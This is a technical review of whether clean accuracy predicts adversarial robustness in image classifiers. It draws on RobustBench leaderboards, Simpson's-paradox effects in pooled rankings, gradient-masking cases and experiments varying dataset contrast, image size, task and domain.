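The networks in the top two rows differ by 0.28 points in accuracy on clean images, or 14 images out of 5,000, but by almost 28 points under the same attack. Their clean accuracies are too close to indicate which network is more robust.

Accuracies in the remaining rows are not directly comparable, because the test budget apparently grows with the training budget. The network trained at ε = 3, in the bottom row, keeps 47.54% accuracy against perturbations up to twelve times as long as those that cut the standard network to 45.92%, so it is more robust than the similar accuracies suggest.

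Some comparisons at a common budget are still possible, because accuracy under attack never exceeds clean accuracy. The network trained at 3 can score at most 69.88% at a test budget of 0.25, so it is less robust at that budget than the network trained at 0.25. Training against much larger changes than the attacker will make therefore lowers both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

Adversarial training also made the rankings by clean accuracy and by accuracy under attack agree more closely. Under standard training, Kendall's τ between the two was only 0.33 for the four ImageNet100 designs. After adversarial training, τ was 1 at budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 3, and 0.67 at a budget of 1, where VGG-16-BN and ResNet-50 swapped places. Four designs are a small sample, but the much larger set of NAS-Bench-201 networks showed the same change.

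### The RobustBench leaderboards

Croce and colleagues exclude from RobustBench any network that has mostly zero gradients, makes random choices, or solves an optimisation problem for every input. Such designs often cause gradient masking. The software also flags a defence if Square Attack lowers its robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. One flagged defence had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.4%.

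As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leader at ℓ∞ = 8/255 is a WideResNet-94-16 trained partly on 300 million synthetic images, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 as the CIFAR-100 leader, with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

Both took the lead when a stronger attack lowered the score of a rival, MeanSparse. MeanSparse modifies an already defended network by adding an operation that flattens small variations in its internal features, which leaves no slope in the flattened regions for a gradient attack to follow. Attackers overcame this with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which replaces such an operation with a smooth substitute when computing gradients.

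| Dataset | Defended network without MeanSparse | MeanSparse under AutoAttack | MeanSparse under the later attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain became a loss. Another CIFAR-10 entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and from fifth place to sixteenth, when attackers used adversarial examples made on the network it was built from.

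### The clean-accuracy cost across 186 models

*VanillaBench*, from July 2026, compares the clean accuracy of 186 defended models on RobustBench with that of undefended models. The undefended models include the best published one on each dataset and, for 184 of the defended models, one with the same or a similar architecture.

| Track | Defended models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best undefended | Gap to matched architecture | Mean clean accuracy of the ten most robust |
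|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 | 93.65% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 | 93.80% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 | 74.87% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 | 77.94% |

Defended models trail the best undefended model by 7.7 to 29.5 points of clean accuracy on average. Comparing matched models roughly halves the gap, so much of it comes from differences in architecture and pretraining. The matched figures are approximate because 94 of the 184 matches use a related architecture rather than the same one. On CIFAR-100, counting only exact matches reduces the gap from 17.5 points to 14.0.

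In the last column, by contrast, the ten most robust models on every track have higher clean accuracy than the average defended model, by 2 points on the ℓ2 track and 5 to 8 on the others. *VanillaBench* ranks models by AutoAttack alone, so its ranking still uses the MeanSparse scores that later attacks lowered. Correcting the CIFAR-10 order replaces one of the ten models and lowers their mean clean accuracy only from 93.65% to 93.5%. The most robust ImageNet model in *VanillaBench*, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, is also a MeanSparse network, so its lead may be overstated.

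Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables. One caption lists the CIFAR-10 models' clean accuracy as 82% to 94% and their robust accuracy as 27% to 64%, but the defended models on the leaderboard range from 44.7% to 95.2% on clean images and from 0% to 73.7% under attack. The evolved NERO-Net network reached roughly 40% under AutoAttack, which would place it near the bottom of the leaderboard, at about 86th.

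### How pooling reverses the relation

Five CIFAR-10 entries from RobustBench show that higher clean accuracy can accompany either higher or lower adversarial robustness. The four defended networks come from one paper on data augmentation, so they share a training method.

| Model | Added training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, undefended | None | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0% |
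| WideResNet-70-16, defended | Real | 92.23% | 66.56% | 72.2% |
| WideResNet-70-16, defended | 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% | 72.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10, defended | 1 million synthetic | 87.33% | 60.73% | 69.5% |
| PreActResNet-18, defended | 1 million synthetic | 83.53% | 56.66% | 67.8% |

Among the four defended networks, the clean and robust rankings are identical, so ρ = 1. Adding the undefended network, which ranks first on clean images and last under attack, lowers ρ to 0.

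The effect grows as the two groups become more equal in size. Suppose a study includes k undefended and m defended models, n in total. Within each group, clean accuracy orders robustness perfectly, but every undefended model is more accurate and less robust than every defended one. Each undefended model then drops m places under attack and each defended one rises k places, which gives

ρ = 1 − 6km / (n² − 1)

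With one undefended model and 99 defended ones, the pooled rank correlation ρ is 0.94. With 50 of each, ρ is −0.50, even though the correlation within each group is still 1. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In a large collection, ρ turns negative once the smaller group makes up more than about 21% of the models.

Among defended models, clean and robust accuracy can still be negatively related when the models use the same method with different trade-off settings. RobustBench lists two CIFAR-100 versions of a method called learnable boundary guided adversarial training, both on a WideResNet-34-10 and without additional techniques. One has 60.64% clean and 29.33% robust accuracy, and the other has 70.25% and 27.16%. The leaderboard does not list the setting that differs between them, but a change in trade-off weight would produce this pattern.

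Mixing two networks gives the same kind of control. Some entries combine the outputs of an accurate ResNet-152 with those of a robust WideResNet-70-16. On CIFAR-100, the robust network appears to be the leader, which alone scores 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust. One mixture scores 83.08% and 41.80%, so it gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robustness. Another scores 85.21% and 38.72%, which gives it the highest clean accuracy on the board but sixth place in robustness. On CIFAR-10, two such mixtures exceed 95% clean accuracy, slightly more than the undefended WideResNet-28-10 on the same board.

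### Extra data, model size and publication year

Defended models with higher clean accuracy also tend to be more robust. Higher accuracy may itself bring robustness, or something else may raise both. Correlations in published leaderboard scores favour the second explanation, more strongly on some datasets than on others.

| Defended models compared | Number | ρ, clean and robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
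| CIFAR-10, all | 98 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy above 40% | 86 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 without added pictures | 20 | −0.48 |
| CIFAR-100, all | 38 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 without added pictures | 13 | 0.52 |

On CIFAR-10, the correlation between clean accuracy and robustness is clearly positive, but it becomes negative when the architecture and training images are held fixed. Two failed defences with high clean accuracy contribute to this. Without them, the correlation is −0.29, which cannot be distinguished from zero with 18 models. On CIFAR-100, the correlation falls but stays positive, so better training methods may have raised accuracy and robustness together. That correlation is also uncertain because it is based on only 13 models.

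Extra training data has a large effect on both clean and robust accuracy. One research group trained the same WideResNet-70-16 with and without additional images. On CIFAR-10, the additional images raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. On CIFAR-100, they raised clean accuracy from 60.86% to 69.15% and robust accuracy from 30.03% to 36.88%. Croce and colleagues had already noted that extra data gives a clear advantage on both measures, so RobustBench labels the entries that use it.

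Increasing model size has a similar but weaker effect on CIFAR-10. When both models were trained with additional images, moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points and robust accuracy by 3.1. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, also points to more data and larger models as factors behind recent progress, citing 50 million additional images on CIFAR-10 and networks such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet.

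Extra data can explain little of the pattern on ImageNet, because 29 of the 30 defended models there use none, according to *VanillaBench*. Model size is a better candidate. Singh, Croce and Hein's *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* developed one training scheme for several architectures, including ConvNeXt networks with a convolutional stem (a few ordinary convolutional layers at the input). Among these networks, clean and robust accuracy both rise with each increase in size, from 73.4% and 50.1% for the smallest (29 million parameters) to 78.1% and 60.5% for the largest (198 million).

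Publication year is mostly a proxy for changes in clean accuracy, architecture and network size. The mean clean accuracy of defended ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, while researchers moved to newer architectures and larger networks. On CIFAR-10, the mean stayed between 84% and 89% until 2022 and reached 93% in 2023.

Between 2018 and 2022, better training methods without extra images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 14 points but did not raise clean accuracy. The 2018 WideResNet-34-10 has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, and one from 2022 has 85.32% and 58.04%. Among models like these, clean accuracy is almost useless for predicting which is more robust.

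### Accurate defended models that are fragile

Several accurate networks at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard had defences that failed. One has 92.80% clean accuracy and 29.35% robust accuracy. Another has 93.79% clean accuracy, slightly more than the overall leader, but only 0.26% robust accuracy. Because of these failures, leaving out the 12 least robust models raises ρ from 0.53 to 0.76. If a developer knows only that a model was trained to resist attacks, the higher figure may not apply.

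*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares robust classifiers with human judgments and lists the accuracy of 17 defended ImageNet models on the same 1,000 pictures. Clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 correlate at about 0.73 across the 17, but some pairs of models depart widely from the trend.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Surviving share |
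|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 73.4% | 50.1% | 68.3% |
| Swin-B, 2022 | 75.3% | 38.8% | 51.5% |
| Swin-B, 2024, trained with MIMIR | 77.6% | 57.7% | 74.4% |
| Swin-B, 2024, another method | 79.1% | 53.1% | 67.1% |
| Swin-L, 2024, trained with MIMIR | 79.0% | 61.4% | 77.7% |
| Swin-L, 2024, another method | 79.6% | 55.5% | 69.7% |

The 2022 Swin-B is about two points more accurate than the ConvNeXt-T on clean pictures but eleven points less accurate under attack, despite having three times as many parameters. A larger model is therefore not always more robust when training methods differ. Sampling noise could explain the Swin-B's 19-picture lead on clean pictures, but not its 113-picture deficit under attack.

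The three Swin-B networks share an architecture, so architecture cannot explain why their robust accuracy ranges from 38.8% to 57.7%. The one with the highest clean accuracy is not the most robust, and the Swin-L network with the higher clean accuracy is likewise the less robust of the two. The model with the highest clean accuracy of all 17, at 79.6%, ranks sixth in robust accuracy. Within each of the two 2024 methods, though, the Swin-L has higher clean and robust accuracy than the Swin-B.

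Testing at a single budget can hide further reversals. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 ImageNet architectures at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 with free adversarial training. This variant needs less computation because it uses each gradient calculation to update both the network and the perturbation. They then tested the models with 20-step PGD on 50,000 images at several budgets. Ranks among the 36 are in brackets.

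| Test budget | ViT-L/16 | NASNet-Large |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 72.35% (1st) | 63.53% (23rd) |
| 1/255 | 54.65% (3rd) | 50.93% (20th) |
| 2/255 | 36.62% (17th) | 38.28% (11th) |
| 4/255 | 12.55% (27th) | 18.99% (2nd) |
| 5/255 | 6.74% (29th) | 12.80% (1st) |

The most accurate network is among the most robust against attacks at half the training budget, but in the bottom third at twice that budget. Awad and colleagues trained the transformers with a different optimiser and schedule from the convolutional networks, so the architecture may not be the cause. ViT-L/16 still ranks second at 4/255 under another attack, which follows gradients averaged over darkened copies of the picture. But that attack leaves it with 29% accuracy, compared with 12.55% under PGD, so PGD gives the better estimate of its robustness.

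Even the advantage of defended models over undefended ones depends on the attacker's access. Awad and colleagues also made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on others, at the very large budget of 16/255. Against examples made on undefended networks, defended models averaged 48.1% accuracy and undefended ones 32.9%. Against examples made on defended networks, defended models averaged only 13.2% and undefended ones 26.6%, so the undefended group, which had higher clean accuracy, was also more robust. Direct attacks on each network at the usual budgets give the opposite result. Awad and colleagues suggest that defended networks come to rely on the same features, so an attack on one damages the others.

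## Whether a ranking carries from one dataset to another

Most of the rankings so far come from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but developers usually need a model for other images. Two claims could justify relying on a benchmark for those images. The first is that the models that best resist attack on one dataset also do so on another. The second is that if clean accuracy predicts robustness on one dataset, it also does so on another. The second claim matters most to developers who can measure clean accuracy on their own images but lack the resources to run strong attacks.

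The clean ranking may predict the robustness ranking on each dataset without the robustness ranking carrying from one dataset to another, or vice versa. Suppose models X, Y and Z rank in that order on dataset A, both on clean images and under attack. If both rankings reverse on dataset B, they still match perfectly on each dataset (τ = 1), but the robustness ranking has not carried over. If only the clean ranking reverses, the robustness ranking carries over perfectly, but the correlation between the two changes from 1 to −1. A dataset can also make every model easier or harder to attack without changing their order.

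### Three networks on four datasets

In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned three networks pretrained on ImageNet (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and the small MobileNetV2) for up to 60 epochs on clean images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and SVHN (house-number digits from street photographs). They attacked each network with FGSM, PGD and random noise at ε from 0.001 to 0.5, and reported the highest and lowest accuracy under each attack. The table gives the lowest accuracy under PGD and the ASR calculated from it.

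| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Lowest PGD accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 92.44% | 23.20% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 88.37% | 17.60% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 86.20% | 14.35% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 73.18% | 6.53% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 66.05% | 5.59% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 61.09% | 4.10% | 93.3% |
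| SVHN | ResNet-50 | 95.26% | 34.18% | 64.1% |
| SVHN | DenseNet-121 | 93.88% | 28.28% | 69.9% |
| SVHN | MobileNetV2 | 93.42% | 22.80% | 75.6% |
| MNIST | DenseNet-121 | 99.66% | 21.23% | 78.7% |
| MNIST | ResNet-50 | 99.50% | 31.89% | 67.9% |
| MNIST | MobileNetV2 | 99.49% | 69.62% | 30.0% |

The networks rank in the same order by clean accuracy and by accuracy under PGD attack, and this order is the same on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The more accurate networks also have a lower attack success rate (ASR), so their higher accuracy under attack does not come only from starting with more correct answers.

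On MNIST, the robustness ranking under PGD is the exact reverse of the clean ranking (τ = −1). Only part of this reversal comes from a change in the robustness ranking. MobileNetV2 moves from last on the other three datasets to first on MNIST, but ResNet-50 stays ahead of DenseNet-121, so τ between the two robustness rankings is −0.33. The rest of the reversal comes from the clean ranking, where DenseNet-121 has overtaken ResNet-50.

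### Sampling error in the clean ranking

The clean ranking on MNIST rests on very few pictures. An accuracy p measured on n pictures has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

DenseNet-121 misclassified 34 of the 10,000 test pictures, ResNet-50 misclassified 50 and MobileNetV2 misclassified 51. For an accuracy of 99.5% measured on 10,000 pictures, the standard error is 0.07 percentage points.

ResNet-50's lead over MobileNetV2 is one picture. If the two networks err on different pictures, the standard error of the difference is about √(50 + 51), or ten pictures. The same percentage gap would reach two standard errors only on a test set of about four million pictures. DenseNet-121 leads ResNet-50 by 16 pictures, with a standard error of about nine. That standard error would be smaller if the networks share errors, because only pictures on which they disagree affect the difference, but John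 and Behmanush give only the totals. They also report each network's best epoch and no repeated training runs, so a different random seed might change the order. On CIFAR-10, however, ResNet-50 leads DenseNet-121 by 407 pictures, about nine standard errors.

MNIST has a ceiling effect on clean accuracy, much as strong attacks create a floor effect on robust accuracy. When every model classifies nearly all clean images correctly, the clean ranking is mostly noise, so it cannot have a stable relation with robustness. If the clean order of three models were random, it would be the exact reverse of their robustness order one time in six.

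### Signs that the attacks failed

On MNIST, MobileNetV2 has the highest accuracy under PGD, at 69.62%, and its 38-point lead is too large to be sampling error. But its accuracy under FGSM falls as low as 10.22%. A working PGD attack should do at least as much damage as FGSM, so PGD's search failed on MobileNetV2. Under FGSM, MobileNetV2 is the least robust of the three models on MNIST, and the ranking differs from the clean-accuracy ranking only in that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 swap places.

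ResNet-50 has a similar problem, since random noise lowers its MNIST accuracy to 7.31% but PGD lowers it only to 31.89%. The lowest accuracy across the three tests is 21.23% for DenseNet-121, 10.22% for MobileNetV2 and 7.31% for ResNet-50. By this measure, DenseNet-121, which has the highest clean accuracy, is also the most robust, and τ changes from −1 to 0.33.

The failure probably extends beyond MNIST. John and Behmanush do not state the norm or the number of PGD steps, but if ε is an ℓ∞ budget on pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every picture the same uniform grey. A classifier gives all these pictures the same label, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class. That share is 1% on CIFAR-100, 10% on CIFAR-10, 11.35% on MNIST and about 20% on SVHN. All twelve PGD scores in the table exceed these limits.

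The scores at the weakest settings are also hard to explain. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 scores 92.44% on clean images but no more than 51.15% under random noise at any strength tested. Noise of size 0.001 changes a pixel value by about a quarter of a step on the 0-255 scale, which should hardly affect a classifier. The drop more likely occurred because the attack code prepared the images differently from the clean test, for example by leaving out a rescaling step. On MNIST, MobileNetV2 still reaches 92.25% at the mildest noise setting, against 76.34% for DenseNet-121 and 73.63% for ResNet-50, so its lead may have little to do with adversarial perturbations. On both CIFAR-100 and SVHN, DenseNet-121's scores under noise match its scores under FGSM to two decimals, which suggests a copying error or the same attack run twice.

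The MNIST reversal is therefore poor evidence that clean accuracy is a misleading guide to robustness on some datasets. The same faults also weaken the evidence from the other three datasets, where the clean-accuracy and robustness rankings agree.

### Pixel distribution

Better evidence comes from experiments that change one property of a dataset and retrain the networks. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) begins with a mathematical example of two datasets that are equally easy to classify but differ greatly in how robust a perfect classifier can be.

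Suppose each picture consists of d independent pixel values, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one dataset, the label depends on whether the first value exceeds 0.5. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change the label only when that value lies within ε of 0.5. This is true of a fraction 2ε of the pictures, or 6.3% when ε is 8/255.

In the other dataset, the label depends on whether the average of all the values exceeds 0.5. Raising or lowering every value by ε moves the average by ε, or 0.031 at the same budget. For a picture with d = 3,072 values, the average typically differs from 0.5 by only about 0.005, so the attacker can push almost any picture across the boundary. Ding and colleagues prove that this is possible for at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) of pictures, which is 92% here. An invertible transformation turns one dataset into the other, and each has a perfect classifier, so clean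 accuracy doesn't reveal the difference.

To test the effect on real pictures, Ding and colleagues altered the contrast of CIFAR-10. Their transformation replaces each pixel value x with

x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

The saturation level p controls how far pixel values move towards black or white. At p = 2 the picture stays the same, and at p = 4 a value of 0.75 becomes 0.85. As p goes to infinity, every value becomes 0 or 1, but people can still recognise the objects. The researchers trained new networks at each level and tested them on pictures at the same level, so no network was tested on unfamiliar contrast.

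The experiments used Wide ResNets of three widths, which differ in the number of filters per layer. The table compares widths 1 and 4. Clean accuracy is measured after standard training. Robust accuracy is measured after adversarial training, under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Saturation level | Clean, width 1 | Clean, width 4 | Robust, width 1 | Robust, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.1% | 93.8% | 34.4% | 33.0% |
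| 2 (original) | 92.5% | 95.0% | 45.5% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 94.5% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 93.8% | 60.4% | 64.0% |
| 16 | 89.4% | 92.9% | 75.5% | 79.4% |

From the original images to level 16, the wider network loses about two points of clean accuracy under standard training but gains 36 points of robust accuracy under adversarial training.

The robustness ranking also changes. The narrower network is more robust at all seven levels tested up to 3, and the wider one is more robust at all seven levels from 4 upwards. A pattern this regular is unlikely to come from random differences between training runs. The wider network has higher clean accuracy at every level, after both standard and adversarial training, so choosing between the two by clean accuracy would give the less robust network on ordinary CIFAR-10 and the more robust one on high-contrast CIFAR-10.

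Overfitting probably explains why the wider network is less robust than the narrower one on the original pictures. Under attack, the wider network correctly classifies 90.3% of its training pictures but only 43.2% of the test pictures, compared with 50.4% and 45.5% for the narrower network. At level 4, the gap between training and test accuracy is 36 points for the wider network, down from 47, and 17 points for the narrower one, up from 5.

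Ding and colleagues made CIFAR-10 pictures brighter or darker with gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a fixed power, as cameras and editing software often do. Clean accuracy under standard training hardly changed, but robust accuracy after adversarial training varied widely. The same training method might therefore get different robustness scores on two datasets that show the same objects under different lighting.

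Robust accuracy can be higher on a harder dataset. Ding and colleagues ran an edge detector over Fashion-MNIST, leaving white outlines on black. With standard training, clean accuracy fell from 92.7% on the original pictures to 88.3% on the outlines, because the outlines contain less information. Robust accuracy after adversarial training rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

### The same pictures with a different task

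Datasets can differ in both their images and their classification task, and the task can affect robustness even when the images stay the same. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) separated the two by blending each CIFAR-10 image equally with an MNIST digit. They trained some networks to classify the digit and others to classify the object.

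Their measure is the area under the curve of accuracy f(ε) under FGSM, divided by clean accuracy:

R = 1 / (0.3 · f(0)) × ∫ f(ε) dε, for ε from 0 to 0.3

R is 1 for a network that the attack never affects. Each figure below is an average over 20 fully trained networks.

| Pictures and task | ResNet-50 | LeNet | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.572 | 0.521 | 0.313 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 0.139 | 0.097 | 0.034 |
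| Blends, name the digit | 0.296 | 0.239 | 0.150 |
| Blends, name the object | 0.084 | 0.087 | 0.023 |

LeNet is a small, early convolutional design, and the fully connected network has one hidden layer. All three designs are four to nine times as robust on MNIST as on CIFAR-10. On the blended pictures, R differs by a factor of about three to seven when only the question changes.

The robustness ranking hardly changes across the four rows. In three of them, ResNet-50 ranks first, LeNet second and the fully connected network third. In the fourth, LeNet leads ResNet-50, but by a margin so small that random differences between training runs could explain it. Because R divides by clean accuracy, this agreement is evidence about the robustness ranking, not about its link with clean accuracy.

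The agreement is also less certain than 20 runs per design might suggest. A ResNet-50 with 80% clean accuracy that guessed at random under attack would score about 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, close to the 0.139 in the table, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 is near chance over most of the budget range. FGSM can also misrank models, as earlier sections showed. The order also depends on when training stops. After 50 epochs on MNIST, LeNet scored 0.544 and ResNet-50 scored 0.405. ResNet-50 didn't pass LeNet's final score until the last 25 of its 125 epochs.

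### Image size

Comparisons between MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet change both the subject and the size of the images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues changed only the size, shrinking the same images to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels and training separate networks at each width. They used Food-30, which contains photographs of 30 kinds of food, and ResynthDB, which contains AI-generated images that the classifier must match to one of ten image generators.

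The next table shows the distortion at which 90% of attacks have succeeded on undefended networks. Distortion is the mean squared change per pixel value, in millionths, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1. The CLIP model is a frozen pretrained encoder with a small trained classifier on top.

| Dataset and width | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV3 | EfficientNetV2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, 64 pixels | 13.5 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 3.99 |
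| Food-30, 400 pixels | 1.72 | 0.449 | 0.845 | 0.612 |
| ResynthDB, 64 pixels | 6.93 | 7.50 | 6.36 | 1.29 |
| ResynthDB, 400 pixels | 0.053 | 0.081 | 0.758 | 0.049 |

Every network tolerates less distortion per pixel value at an image width of 400 pixels than at 64. The robustness order also changes between these widths, the smallest and largest, with τ = 0.33 on both datasets. On Food-30, MobileNetV3 falls from second place to last. On ResynthDB, EfficientNetV2 rises from third to first, and at 400 pixels it tolerates more than nine times as much distortion as the next network. The order at 64 pixels is uncertain because the three convolutional networks are within 20% of each other on both datasets, but the gaps at 400 pixels are large.

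The robustness rankings on Food-30 and ResynthDB also agree less at the larger image size, with τ falling from 0.67 at 64 pixels to 0 at 400 pixels. Ranking these four networks by robustness on full-size food photographs would therefore not help predict their robustness ranking at identifying image generators. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that vulnerability grows faster with image size when a task depends on weak cues, as telling generators apart presumably does.

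Adversarial training does not make the ranking consistent. With all defences included, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 is the most robust model on Food-30 at every width. On ResynthDB, the most robust model is an adversarially trained MobileNetV3 at 64 and 128 pixels, an adversarially trained EfficientNetV2 at 256, and CLIP with JPEG-compressed input at 400. The CLIP result is less certain because JPEG compression rounds values, which can hide gradients from an attack.

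Whether models are less robust on larger images depends partly on how distortion is measured, because the same change per pixel value produces a larger ℓ2 norm in a larger image. On Food-30, as images grow from 64 to 400 pixels, the ℓ2 norm needed to fool ResNet-50 rises from 0.41 to 0.91, even though the change per pixel value shrinks. On ResynthDB, the norm falls from 0.29 to 0.16, so the model is less robust on larger images by either measure. The choice of measure does not affect the order of models within a row of the table, because all images in a row are the same size.

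Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, found a similar effect under ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. They trained one small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images at widths of 14, 28 and 56 pixels. Without a defence, robustness was highest on the 14-pixel images, with one exception. When they smoothed or compressed the images to remove perturbations, robustness at small budgets was usually higher on the larger images, because the defence destroyed too much of the small ones. At 16/255, robustness was again higher on the small images under several combinations of attack and defence. Because the study used only one network, its results concern the level of robustness, not the ranking of models.

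Two datasets may not give equally informative tests even at the same budget, as the floor effect in Klabunde and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results showed.

### Classes, separation and training-set size

Adding classes gives an untargeted attacker more wrong labels to aim for. In a linear classifier with raw scores z and weights w, the ℓ2 distance from a correctly labelled picture to the nearest error is

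min over j ≠ y of (z_y − z_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

where y is the correct class. An extra class adds one more candidate to this minimum, so it can shorten the distance but not lengthen it, provided that the existing scores stay the same. Retraining changes those scores, so the rule is only approximate in practice.

CIFAR-100 fits this expectation: models have lower robust accuracy on it than on CIFAR-10, both in John and Behmanush's results and on the RobustBench leaderboards. But CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so the comparison doesn't show whether the number of classes causes the difference. None of the experiments described here varied only the number of classes, and it is unknown whether doing so would change how models rank.

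Class separation has a clearer effect on robustness but does not determine it alone. Ding and colleagues estimated separation from the ℓ2 distances between each picture and the nearest pictures of other classes. Across their altered datasets, robust accuracy was generally higher where separation was greater. They then rescaled two versions of MNIST to match the separation of a third, blurred version. At this shared separation of 7.12, adversarially trained networks kept their original answer under attack for 91.3% of the blurred digits, 94.6% of the ordinary ones and 98.6% of the purely black-and-white ones. The comparison used one network design, so it cannot show whether the ranking of models changes between datasets.

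Training-set size also affects the level of robust accuracy. Ding and colleagues trained on 1,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 pictures and on the full sets. Robust accuracy kept rising with more data on the altered CIFAR-10 sets but levelled off at about 27,000 pictures on MNIST. More data might also change how the networks rank by helping those that overfit most, such as the wider Wide ResNet, but the experiments did not compare widths at each training-set size.

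### Medical, satellite and traffic-sign images

Medical datasets differ in nearly all these properties. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 for adversarially trained models on five datasets of small medical images. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy of each class so that common diagnoses do not dominate. The ASR column is calculated from these scores, so it also weights each class equally.

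| Dataset | Pictures | Classes | Clean | Under AutoAttack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | 2 | 83.68% | 73.85% | 11.7% |
| PathMNIST | Tissue samples | 9 | 76.08% | 57.45% | 24.5% |
| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound | 2 | 74.75% | 64.79% | 13.3% |
| OrganSMNIST | Abdominal CT scans | 11 | 73.71% | 67.88% | 7.9% |
| OctMNIST | Retinal scans | 4 | 72.60% | 59.00% | 18.7% |

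PathMNIST has the second-highest clean accuracy and the lowest accuracy under attack. OrganSMNIST has the most classes and the lowest attack success rate, so the number of classes does not determine robustness across tasks. Models that relied on nonrobust features, meaning patterns that predict the label but can be altered by a small perturbation, fell to 0% accuracy on every dataset. These rows compare datasets, not competing models, so they cannot show whether the most accurate model for chest X-rays is also the most robust.

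A comparison of models on BreastMNIST would have more sampling error than one on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The BreastMNIST test set has 156 images, so the standard error of an accuracy near 75% is about 3.5 percentage points. Many differences between good models would be smaller than that.

Many models have been ranked on satellite pictures. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on each of six datasets, once with the classic adversarial training loss and once with the TRADES loss, giving 80 models per dataset. Five of the datasets contain ordinary photographs of subjects such as flowers, pets and cars, and the sixth, UC Merced Land Use, contains aerial views in 21 categories. The paper measured each model's accuracy on clean pictures, under AutoAttack in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, and under ordinary damage such as blur.

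The study reports the average absolute Spearman correlation across all ten pairs of these measures. For the aerial views it is 0.81, well within the range for the photographs, which runs from 0.68 for pets to 0.85 for cars. A high average could come mainly from agreement between the three attacks, since only three of the ten pairs compare clean accuracy with an attack. But even if the other seven correlations on the aerial views were all a perfect 1, these three would have to average (8.07 − 7)/3 = 0.36, where 8.07 is the sum of all ten. The true figure is probably higher. For pets the same calculation gives no useful minimum.

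Clean accuracy therefore appears to be somewhat related to robustness among adversarially fine-tuned models on aerial views, much as it does among defended models on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet leaderboards. Part of the robustness ranking also carries over, since a convolutional network came first overall on each of the six datasets. The exact order near the top is less certain because the aerial test set has only 420 images, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points at 80% accuracy.

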